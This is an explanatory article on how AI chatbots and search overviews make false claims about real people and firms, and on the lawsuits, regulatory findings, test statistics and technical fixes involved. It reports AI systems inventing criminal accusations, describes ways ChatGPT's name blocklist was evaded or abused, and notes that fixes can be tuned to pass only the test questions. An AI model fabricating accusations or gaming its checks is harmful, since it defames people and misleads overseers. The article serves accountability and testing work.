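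The federal and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI had broken the accuracy rules. British Columbia's regulator found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about the person it described, or where the information went to another organisation. Quebec's regulator made no finding on accuracy, because the province's rule covers only information used to make a decision about someone, and the regulator had no evidence that ChatGPT had used information that way. All four regulators found that OpenAI had failed to give people a proper way to correct information about themselves.

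The report also describes how OpenAI handles requests for correction. The person sends details of the error, with links to the chats where it appeared. OpenAI checks that the information concerns the person asking, then tests whether the model still produces it. If the claim is confirmed as false, OpenAI may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the right answer. If that fails, it puts the person's name or other details on a blocklist and filters questions and answers that contain them.

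The identity check is the weak point. If OpenAI can't establish that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, as may happen with a common name, it neither corrects nor blocks the information. OpenAI gave the regulators no figures on how often this happens. People who share a name with someone else are the most exposed, and a model is also most likely to confuse them with a stranger.

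During the investigation, OpenAI added two measures. After a correction request, it can prompt the model to search the web whenever someone asks about the person concerned, so that the answer draws on current sources. For public figures, it can now block a single false detail and keep the rest. OpenAI told Schrems in 2024 that it couldn't do this, so if the measure works as described, one of its main defences against his complaint is out of date.

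The federal regulator accepted these measures and declared the accuracy and correction complaints "conditionally resolved". The web search should help someone like Holmen, whose murder convictions ChatGPT invented. It would help less if the web has nothing about the person, and it could make things worse if the false claim came from a web page.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* lists further steps that OpenAI promised to take, with deadlines of up to six months, such as clearer data exports and protection for the children of public figures. None of them involves telling users that an earlier answer was false.

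### Suing in America

A company can sue for defamation even though it has no rights under the GDPR. It must show that a false and damaging statement about it reached someone else and, in the United States, that the defendant was at fault to some degree. A private claimant may only need to prove carelessness, while a public figure must prove actual malice, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

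That requirement helps AI providers, since no employee reads an answer before it goes out. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial. The evidence about the one ChatGPT exchange at issue did not show that a reasonable reader would have believed the answer. Walters also argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it made things up. The court rejected this argument because he had offered no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

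Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and political activist, says he repeatedly told Google about false claims its chatbot made about him. In December 2023 he discovered that the chatbot, then called Bard, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, tagging the company and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. He posted again in February 2024. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned.

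Google's legal department received letters from Starbuck on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His complaint lists 22 false statements that he says Google's AI made after the second letter, five of them on 14 August. They include claims about criminal convictions, sexual assault accusations and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. The claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 appears four times in 13 days. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true.

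In July, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling does not establish that Starbuck's account is right. It also does not settle whether an AI answer can be defamatory, because Google conceded that point for the purposes of the motion.

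The letters set the case apart from *Walters*. To prove actual malice against a company, a claimant must show what the people responsible for the publication knew. Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, and that Starbuck hadn't said exactly what was in them or explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams found that none of these objections defeated the claim, because it was possible that the right people at Google had read the letters, had been able to act, and had done nothing while the statements kept appearing. Starbuck still has to prove that this happened.

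He may also struggle to show who read the claims. Two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them, but his complaint does not name either of them. He also cites an output from the AI that put the number of users given false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe one statement from a system he accused of constant lying. The judge let the figure stand for now because it was at least possible. It is very weak evidence, because a model has no count of other people's conversations unless somebody supplies one.

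Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar contractor, has a stronger case on this point because it says former customers told it what they had read.

### The Munich judgment

The German publishers in the Verlagshaus24 case went to court over a claim that was only a few months old. PPC Land, a trade publication that covered the judgment in detail, sets out what happened in 2026:

- On 20 January, a search for the publisher's name with the German word for a scam produced an AI Overview that began by agreeing that the company was known for dubious business practices.
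- On 26 January, another search produced a similar text. The first source cited under both was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.
- On 2 February, the publishers' lawyer sent Google a letter and an email demanding that it stop. Google answered the same day that it could not process the emailed complaint and referred the lawyer to an online form, so the publishers submitted it again there.
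- On 10 February, the overview was still much the same.
- On 24 February, Google asked for more information.
- On 23 April, the court held a hearing, and on 28 May it ruled largely for the publishers.

Munich Regional Court I prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. For two decades, German courts had held search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone reported an obvious violation. The Munich judges did not apply this rule to AI Overviews. The overview used Google's own words and structure, and its most damaging claim, that the publishers were connected to companies that trick people into subscriptions, appeared in none of the sources. If Google were not responsible for that claim, the publishers would have had nobody to sue over it.

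Google said that it had since revised the system and that the texts were gone. The court thought there was still a danger of repetition, because Google had not signed the usual undertaking to pay a penalty if the claim appeared again, and because with this kind of algorithm its return "cannot be reliably ruled out".

The publishers won only part of their case. They lost on the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the court did not consider it damaging enough to require Google to prove it true, and the publishers had not proved it false. They also lost on a statement that readers might have inferred but that neither overview contained. The judgment grants only preliminary relief, and Google can appeal it.

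In September 2025 a German court in Frankfurt accepted that a false AI search overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview about his field was not false.

Google had about three weeks after the first complaint to check whether the publishers ran subscription scams, and at the end of it was asking for more information. The court thought Google could have simply compared the overview with the sources it cited, without contacting anybody. That argument is strongest where a system searches the web and cites what it finds. If a model invents a prosecution without consulting any page, there are no sources to compare the answer with, and the provider would have to look at court records or ask the accused firm for proof.

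The judges did not decide whether a provider is responsible before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. Their order applies only to future answers, so it does not help a customer who read the overview in January and cancelled a subscription.

### Warnings, links and leading questions

Providers usually defend themselves by pointing to their warning that AI can make mistakes. That warning helped OpenAI in *Walters*, where the evidence showed what warnings the user had received. In Starbuck's case, Judge Adams declined Google's request to consider its disclaimers because nothing yet showed which warnings, if any, had appeared to the people who read the claims. The Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT's warning was in small grey type at the bottom of the window, below the text box, where many users might not notice it.

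Even a prominent warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so a homeowner can't learn from it that the sentence about a roofer being prosecuted for fraud is false. Before anyone complains, a general warning may be as much as a provider can honestly offer. Once the roofer has sent proof that nobody prosecuted him, the provider knows which sentence is false. Readers need to know that too, and they can't learn it from the general warning.

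Google also argued in Munich that sensible users don't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges cited a rule from German press law that people who read only the front page may take a complete statement there at face value. The speaker stays responsible even if more research would have exposed the error. The court added that an overview would lose most of its usefulness if everybody had to check every link.

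Checking is also harder than the argument suggests. Anyone who opened the first source under the Verlagshaus24 overview would have found an article about other companies and might well have assumed that the evidence was in the next source. GPT-3.5 gave no sources. When the Canadian investigators asked ChatGPT to confirm a false statement that an academic had worked on a certain project, ChatGPT confidently repeated it.

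A stronger defence is that the claimant coaxed the system into making the false statement. Google says this about the chatbot's supposed confession that it had been built to damage Starbuck's reputation, and Google may well be right, but Adams could not assume so before seeing the prompts. A statement that appears only after long and pointed questioning has probably reached only the questioner, so ordering a public correction would make little sense.

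Ordinary users can also ask suggestive questions. People type a company's name and the word "scam" when they are about to pay and want reassurance, and a customer may ask whether anyone has complained about a roofer for the same reason. If the system tends to answer yes to such questions, the error reaches people who are deciding whether to hire the firm, and the provider can hardly blame them for asking.

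### What the Digital Services Act adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes it as a Very Large Online Search Engine. The tier is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. The extra duties apply four months after OpenAI received notice, which is January 2027 according to the Commission.

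*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish reports. An auditor could reasonably ask how often ChatGPT makes false accusations and what OpenAI does about complaints. But the roofing firm gets no new right to have a particular claim corrected, and one invented prosecution is a very small part of any risk assessment, even though it is a disaster for the firm.

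The designation may also miss false claims that a model generates without a search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves documents but not the part that generates conversation. A false answer based on a misread web page would fall under the new duties, while the same answer produced without a search might not. Users would have trouble telling whether ChatGPT had searched. Stan also sees a drawback to calling ChatGPT a platform, because platforms are shielded from liability for what their users post.

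The EU's AI Act does not help the firm either. The Munich court used the Act's definition of a provider to decide that Google was responsible for the overview, but noted that under the Act people can only complain to market surveillance authorities.

### False claims about nobody in particular

All the complaints and lawsuits so far have come from people the false claims were about. If an assistant tells a parent the wrong dose of a children's medicine, the claim isn't about anyone. The dose is not personal data, so the GDPR gives nobody a right to have it corrected. Defamation law doesn't apply either, because it requires the statement to refer to the person who sues. Canada's accuracy rule covers only personal information.

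If a newspaper that belongs to IPSO printed the same wrong dose, the Editors' Code would require it to correct the error, and any reader could complain, as one did about the Hull Daily Mail. The laws discussed here place no equivalent duty on AI providers.

The Digital Services Act comes closest because it requires the largest services to assess risks to public health. If ChatGPT's search function often got medicine doses wrong, OpenAI would have to assess and reduce that risk. But it could do so by improving later answers, without telling a parent who had already measured out medicine based on a wrong one.

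## Testing how often a system makes a false claim, before and after a fix

A provider that receives a complaint about a false claim needs to know how often its system makes the claim and, after attempting a fix, whether the system has stopped making it. A single response from the system can't show either, because the claim may appear or be absent by chance.

### Recording the complaint

The most important part of a complaint record is the exact prompt, with any earlier messages in the conversation. The record should also give the date and time, the product, the language, whether the system searched the web, and the model version if shown. Feiner's *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* reports Google's objection that Robby Starbuck did not identify the prompts behind the answers he is suing over. A screenshot should show the whole window, because lawyers may later argue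 about whether the user saw a warning.

The provider then has to establish that the claim is false. It can ask the roofing firm for its company number, former names and directors' names, and search the court records for the years in question. It should also write down the exact statement it found to be false. If a consumer protection office once sent the firm a warning letter, for example, "the authorities contacted the firm about a complaint" would be true, but "the firm was prosecuted" would still be false. A tester who confused the two would count accurate answers as errors.

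### When the answer does not come back

An engineer who pastes in the customer's prompt may well get an answer that doesn't mention fraud. If the claim appears in 8% of answers, a single attempt misses it 92% of the time. The chance that n attempts all miss it is 0.92ⁿ, which is 43% for ten attempts. Getting that chance below 5% takes 36 attempts, or 299 if the claim appears in only 1% of answers.

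Even thousands of attempts may fail to reproduce a false claim if the conditions differ from those of the original conversation. The provider may have replaced the model since the complaint, a web page that the system relied on may have disappeared, or the customer's account may hold memories that the engineer's account lacks. Failing to reproduce the claim therefore doesn't show that the customer invented the answer. If the provider has stored the conversation, it can look up what the system wrote.

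### Choosing the questions

The claim rate is the share of answers to a defined set of questions that contain the false claim. It depends heavily on which questions are in the set. In an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, 48% of assistants' answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, not counting problems with sources. The figure was 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

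The audit's method is a good model. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The organisers drew the questions from real audience searches and did not choose them to cause errors. Testers opened a new chat for each question, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and saved each answer with its sources. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing these results at a United Nations event in July 2026.

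Some features of the audit would not suit a test of one false claim. The testers began each question with "Use NPR sources where possible", or the same phrase with another broadcaster's name, which most users don't do. Several broadcasters also lifted their technical blocks on AI systems for the audit. Finally, the testers collected only one answer from each assistant for each version of a question, so an assistant that always got a question wrong could have received the same rating as one that got it wrong half the time.

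For the roofing firm, a tester could write 20 questions that customers might ask, then ask each one in English and Spanish, with web search on and off, from five different accounts, for a total of 400 answers. One account could be new, another could be set to the firm's home town, and another could have a history of chats about building work. The tester should use both search settings because a claim that comes from a web page may disappear when search is off, and the system may stop making an invented claim when search is on.

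The questions should be open-ended, like those customers type. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) put 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots in February 2026. The best scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions but lost 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words. A multiple-choice test of the fraud claim could therefore make the assistant look more reliable than it is. Leading questions such as "Wasn't this firm prosecuted for fraud?" belong in a separate set with its own rate, because they may draw out a claim that few ordinary users would see.

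It also helps to spread the questions over several days. Answers can be wrong one day and right the next, as suggested by the title of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity's benchmark followed five leading models for ten weeks, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026).

Google doesn't show an AI Overview for every search, so the tester must also decide whether to measure the share of overviews that contain a false claim or the share of all searches that show people one. When IPPR's *Revealed*, an analysis by a British think tank, tried 100 news queries with personalisation switched off, Google produced an overview for 61. If 8% of those overviews had contained a false claim, about 5% of the searches would have shown one.

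### Scoring the answers

Few answers will repeat the claim in the customer's exact words. The table shows one way to sort the 400 test answers, with invented counts.

| What the answer does | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim | "The firm was prosecuted for fraud in 2023." | 26 |
| Attributes it to someone | "According to a local news site, the firm was prosecuted for fraud." | 6 |
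| Hints at it | "Look into the firm's legal history before you pay a deposit." | 12 |
| Denies it | "There is no record of any prosecution." | 4 |
| Does not mention it | Prices, opening hours, or a refusal to answer | 352 |

Assertions and attributions should both count, because a homeowner learns of a prosecution from either. That gives 32 answers, or 8%. Hints are harder to judge. In the EBU audit, Copilot combined Elon Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser with the row over whether he had made a Nazi salute, which misleadingly implied that one had caused the other. A tester can report hints separately. In the roofing example, including them would raise the rate to 11%, while counting only plain assertions would lower it to 6.5%, so testers need to set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

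An answer that denies the claim does not count towards the claim rate, though it may tell a customer about a rumour she had never heard. Some answers contradict themselves. For example, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and, in the same answer, that he had died in April. An answer that both asserts and denies the prosecution should count as containing the claim, since some readers will believe the assertion.

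The EBU's raters called an inaccuracy significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it. Staff at each broadcaster then checked every significant problem the raters reported. Checking only reported problems removes false alarms but doesn't catch errors the raters missed. After a fix, missed errors are the greater danger, so a second person should also reread a sample of the answers in which the raters found no problems.

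### From test answers to people

If the claim rate among the 3,000 customers was also 8%, the assistant told about 240 of them that the firm had been prosecuted. All these numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Another 400 answers would probably contain a few more or fewer false claims. The usual measure of this chance variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of answers. Here it is √(0.08 × 0.92/400), or about 1.4 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 8%, from 5.3% to 10.7%.

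The rough method works badly for rates near zero. The Wilson interval works better. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 8%, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. The interval runs from about 5.7% to 11.1%, or from 172 to 332 customers. Allowing for chance variation among the customers would widen the customer range slightly.

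The 95% interval does not account for a test whose mix of questions differs from what customers asked. Suppose half the test questions asked whether anyone had complained about the firm, and these produced 28 of the 32 false answers. The rate of false answers would be 14% for questions about complaints and 2% for the rest. If one customer in five asked about complaints, the overall rate would be 4.4% and the assistant would have misled about 132 people. If four in five did, the rate would be 11.6% and the number about 348. Both rates fall outside the interval. The provider can reduce this error by weighting the test results to match the mix of questions customers asked, if it knows that mix.

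### After the fix

Suppose the provider changes the system, repeats the test and finds no false claims in 400 answers. The rough formula now gives a standard error of zero, as if the provider could be certain that the claim had gone. To see how much doubt remains, let p be the true rate after the fix. The chance that one answer is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

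(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If 400 answers are all clean, the upper bound on the rate of the false claim is 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, about 22 of the next 3,000 users would get the false claim. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. If one of the 3,000 contains the claim, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the provider would need roughly 4,700 answers in total, with no further false claims, to bring it back to 0.1%.

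A provider can generate and score thousands of answers automatically, but the owner of a roofing firm can't do so by hand. Whether an upper bound on the rate of a false claim is low enough depends on how many people ask and how much harm the claim does. If a million people asked about a celebrity, a rate of 0.75% would mean that 7,500 of them received the false claim.

A smaller improvement may be due to chance. If the count fell from 32 in 400 to 20 in 400, the rate would have dropped from 8% to 5%, but the 95% interval for the drop would run from about −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points, which includes zero, so the fix might have had no effect.

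### Where the rule of three fails

The rule assumes that the answers are independent, but 20 answers to the same question are not. If the wording of a question completely determined whether the claim appeared, the 400 answers would provide only as much evidence as 20, and the upper bound would be about 14% rather than 0.75%. Real answers usually fall between complete independence and complete dependence on wording, so adding new wordings is generally more useful than repeating old ones.

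The test questions must also resemble what future users will ask. Engineers who have seen the questions may unintentionally fix the system's answers to only those questions. For example, an output filter that blocks the words "prosecuted for fraud" would pass every question in the set but still let through "convicted of cheating customers". The provider should therefore withhold some of the test questions from the engineers making the fix.

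Scoring errors also weaken the bound. If the scorer misses one false claim in ten, the bound after 400 apparently clean answers rises to 0.83%. A scorer that wrongly flags 1% of clean answers would flag about 30 answers in a set of 3,000 that contains no false claims, so a person has to read whatever an automatic scorer flags.

The assistant would also get a claim rate of zero if it refused to discuss the roofing firm. Testers should therefore report the claim rate together with the share of refusals and the share of useful, accurate answers. Assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions in the EBU audit, so a sudden rise in refusals after a fix would be easy to notice.

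Finally, a test that finds no false claims covers only the period in which the tester ran it. The Munich court did not accept that the danger of repetition had passed just because Google's false texts no longer appeared. Publishing accurate information elsewhere may not stop a system from making false claims either. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online, and got misinformation both before and after it had published articles about those claims and images.

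### Keene v. Google

James Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025, and again after 27 June, about AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to his amended complaint, Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. The overview that described him as serving life in a North Carolina prison is dated 15 June 2026, more than a year after he first complained to Google.

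A later overview, on 8 July, allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and one on 27 September a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says an overview the next day reported that he was sentenced in 1996 to ten years for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. In the complaint, he denies that he ever sold guns, faced a weapons charge or was a drug kingpin.

If the allegations are true, the June 2026 overview repeated a claim that Google had known about for a year. The later overviews made different claims, so a test that counted only answers mentioning a life sentence would have missed them all, even though they still falsely accused Keene of crimes. Google would have needed to measure both how often its answers mentioned the life sentence and how often they made any false criminal allegation about him.

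The dates don't show whether the life sentence claim stopped and later returned. As reported, the complaint has no dated statement between late June 2025 and mid-June 2026. It also alleges that Google failed to take reasonable steps, so there may have been no fix. Monthly tests would have shown whether the claim had returned or had never stopped. Screenshots can't show how often the claim appeared either, but Keene names other people who he says saw the same or similar results, so a quirk of his own account is a less likely explanation.

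In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed. Google had argued that the overviews were starting points for research rather than statements of fact, and pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes". The court found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. It did not decide whether the allegations are true.

The case treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent in connection with a particular matter, so he must prove actual malice. Test results could matter a good deal to that question. If Google tested repeatedly after his complaints and found nothing, that would support an argument that it believed the problem was over. Tests that kept turning up the claim would help Keene.

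### Testing every new version

Tests showing that one model no longer makes a false claim provide little evidence about its replacement. The provider may have trained the new model from scratch on data that still contain the claim, and a repair to the old model's parameters does not carry over automatically. New instructions or a change to the search system can also bring the claim back in the same model.

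A system's model can change before an audit of it is published. In May and June 2025, the EBU's testers used GPT-4o, which was the default model in the free version of ChatGPT at the time. By 16 October, five days before the report came out, the default was a version of GPT-5. Copilot and Perplexity did not offer a choice of model or show which one they were using, so the auditors could record only "default". A provider, by contrast, knows which version produced each answer and can test a new one before releasing it.

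Comparing two versions requires the same questions and the same product. The BBC compared its part of the audit with its earlier study, and the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the earlier study and 237 in the later one, that fall is larger than chance would usually produce. But the BBC used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, and the second set of questions was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

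Regular tests also catch rare claims. If a false claim appears in one answer in a thousand, a single test of 400 answers would miss it about two times in three. Twelve monthly tests of the same size would have about a 99% chance of catching it at least once, provided the rate stayed the same.

### What a regulator could ask to see

The EBU report calls on AI developers to publish their results regularly by language and market, and the organisation says in its press release that independent monitoring must continue because the technology changes quickly. A regulator looking into one false claim would need more detail than a published average. It could ask for the original complaint, the evidence that the claim was false, the full set of questions and the reasons for choosing them, every answer with its date and model version, and the scoring rules. It could then rescore a sample of the answers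 itself. It could also run its own questions that the provider hadn't seen, which would expose a fix that worked only on the provider's test.

The regulator should ask for every test the provider ran, including the ones that went badly. If the system still makes the false claim in 1% of its answers after a fix, a test of 400 answers has about a 2% chance of finding no false claims. A provider that runs 20 such tests has about a 30% chance of getting at least one with that result. If it shows the regulator only that test, the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.75%, which is below the true rate.

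## Stopping the system from repeating the claim

Once tests have shown that 8% of answers about the roofing firm mention a fraud prosecution, the provider has to decide what to change. It can check answers before users see them, give the model extra instructions, correct the pages the system reads, alter the model's parameters, or withdraw the product. An engineer can add a simple filter in about an hour, but quick fixes like this leave the model unchanged. Retraining a large model takes months, and slow fixes can also damage parts of the model that were working.

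### Output filters

An output filter is a check outside the model that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it. The crudest kind compares the answer with a list of forbidden words. It takes very little computation and works the same way whether the model made up the claim or repeated it from a source.

ChatGPT has used such a list since 2023, though few people noticed until late November 2024, when Reddit users found that typing the name "David Mayer" anywhere in a conversation brought up an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media got the same result with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. By the time Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) appeared, users had found that the names Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

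The first case was probably that of Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact exposed the misconduct. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. That same month, Turley wrote that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a Washington Post article that never existed. He said OpenAI never contacted him. *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (Turley, 2024) describes the logic he sees in blocking his name: "there is no false story if there is no discussion of the individual."

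Zittrain asked OpenAI about the filter, and the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025) reprints his account. The company told him that it treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making things up about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023, and the company planned to replace it with something more refined. Zittrain had never complained, but someone at OpenAI had apparently checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors and disliked the result. According to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said it had blocked "David Mayer" because a tool wrongly flagged the name for privacy protection.

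A filter that matches the name David Mayer blocks it no matter which David Mayer a user means. People guessed at who had prompted the block, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* described a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant as a likely candidate. Whoever it was, everyone else with that name could not use ChatGPT for anything that included it. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

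The block was also easy to evade and abuse. Zittrain found that ChatGPT would discuss him if the user included his middle initial. The filter did not cover OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build products on its models, so those products could still repeat what the filter blocked in ChatGPT. Anyone could also stop ChatGPT from reading a web page by putting a blocked name on it. One engineer showed that a blocked name in faint type inside a picture of a maths problem could end the conversation.

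OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" by early December 2024. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, found that ChatGPT still did not respond to questions about Turley. OpenAI later added the option of blocking a single false detail, which it described to Canada's regulators, but this did not replace the blocklist.

Blocking the roofing firm's name would be a poor solution. In the invented example, it would stop all 3,000 conversations to prevent 240 false claims, and 2,760 customers would lose an answer that had nothing wrong with it. Blocking the name only when it appears near "prosecuted" or "fraud" is better, but it would also block "there is no record that the firm was ever prosecuted" and miss reworded accusations.

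A second language model that reads each answer about the firm could tell these sentences apart. If it catches 95% of the false claims and wrongly blocks 2% of the clean answers, the claim rate falls from 8% to 0.4%. Then 12 customers get the claim instead of 240, and about 55 lose a good answer. The provider pays for a second model run, but only on answers that mention the firm.

Chat products show text as the model writes it, so the timing of the check also matters. ChatGPT sometimes stopped just before Zittrain's name and sometimes a couple of syllables into it. A customer could read "prosecuted for fraud" and then see it disappear, which might look more suspicious than the sentence alone. The provider can avoid this by holding back answers about the firm until the check has finished, though this delays them slightly.

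### Added instructions

The provider can also put the correction into the instructions that come before the user's question: "This firm, company number [number], has never been prosecuted. Do not confuse it with firms of similar names." This takes minutes to write and doesn't require training the model. A provider with thousands of corrections couldn't put them all in front of every question, so it would need software that adds each correction only when the firm it concerns comes up.

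A developer can also instruct the model to search the web, as OpenAI now does after some correction requests. That would probably help a firm with a website and an entry in the company register, unless the false claim came from a web page.

Instructions influence a model's answers, but the model doesn't always follow them. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives an extreme example with IKE, a method that changes a model's answers through the prompt alone. With 1,000 facts to correct, small open models gave the new answer without the old one only 0.4% of the time. One clear sentence about one firm should work far more often, especially in a large commercial model, but the provider can't assume it always will.

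The usual side effect of instructing a model not to repeat a false claim is that it mentions the correction when nobody asked. A homeowner who asks what a new roof costs may be told that the firm "has never been prosecuted for fraud" and wonder whether it did something wrong. Testers can catch this by counting denials in answers to questions about prices and opening hours. If the instruction is too weak, the model tends to keep repeating the claim in long conversations or when questions are worded unusually, because other text can outweigh the instruction.

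### Correcting the source

When the system took the claim from a page, the provider has to find out which page and what is wrong with it. An engineer can run the question, list the documents the system retrieved and read them instead of relying on the citations.

If the page itself is false, like the satirical post about the boxing match, the provider can stop retrieving it or ask its owner to correct it. The provider can exclude a page quickly and on its own. Getting the owner to correct it takes longer, but also fixes the claim for every other system that reads the page. The provider then has to refresh its stored copy, or the system will keep reading the old version.

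If the system misread an accurate page, excluding that page would be a mistake. A local newspaper's report that another roofer was prosecuted, for example, is useful to that roofer's customers. The provider should instead attach the right company number to the article, or instruct the model to check a firm's full name and town before connecting a court case to it.

Correcting a source has few side effects when it concerns one page. Excluding a whole website is riskier, since the provider could remove years of good reporting from the system's answers because of one bad article. Source correction usually fails because another site has repeated the claim and the system finds that copy once the first page is gone. Asking the test questions again with search on will show whether this has happened. If the claim still appears with search off, the model may also have learned it in training, and correcting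 the page won't be enough.

### Changing one fact inside the model

Knowledge editing changes a small part of a model's parameters so that the model states a different fact. One of the best-known methods is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It requires access to the parameters, so only the provider or someone running an open model can use it.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. ROME treats one part of a layer as a memory. In that part, a grid of numbers, the matrix W, turns an input called a key into an output called a value. When the text contains the roofing firm's name, the key represents the firm and the value represents what the model associates with the firm.

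To choose a layer, the researchers scramble the name inside the model so that it no longer gives its usual answer, then restore the internal numbers layer by layer and see where the answer comes back. They record the key k₁ that the chosen layer produces for the name, averaged over several texts, and search for a value v₁ that makes the model state the new fact. Then they replace W with

W′ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁)(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁).

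The first bracket is the difference between the desired value and the current one. Multiplying W′ by k₁ cancels the other terms and leaves exactly v₁. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, and using its inverse makes the change affect those keys less. The added matrix has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

A small example, in which each key and value has two numbers, shows what can go wrong. The first number of a value stands for "licensed" and the second for "prosecuted". Suppose W has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and C has no effect. The roofing firm's key is (1, 0), so its value is (0, 1), meaning "prosecuted". The engineer wants the value to be (1, 0), meaning "licensed". The formula gives a new matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which changes the firm's value to (1, 0) as intended. An unrelated firm with the key (0, 1) has the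 value (1, 0) both before and after the edit.

Suppose a firm with a similar name, whose key is (0.8, 0.6), really was prosecuted. Its value was (0.6, 0.8) before the edit, with "prosecuted" ahead, and is (1.4, 0) after it, with "prosecuted" behind. The edit has removed a true claim about this firm because its key overlaps with the key of the firm being corrected. Real keys have thousands of numbers and most overlap very little, so the effect is usually much smaller.

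Later methods deal with other limits. MEMIT corrects many facts in one calculation and spreads the change over several layers. MEND trains a second network to predict how the parameters should change. GRACE and WISE leave the original parameters unchanged and store corrected facts in a separate memory.

### How edits perform in realistic use

Researchers have often reported success rates close to 100% for these methods. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested them on questions that models had got wrong, such as whom the photographer Grete Stern married. They scored each edit first as earlier papers had, then in a way closer to real use. The table gives results for one open model, Llama-2-7b-chat.

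| Method | Earlier scoring | Realistic scoring | Realistic scoring, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 61.1% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 41.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 12.2% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 8.7% |

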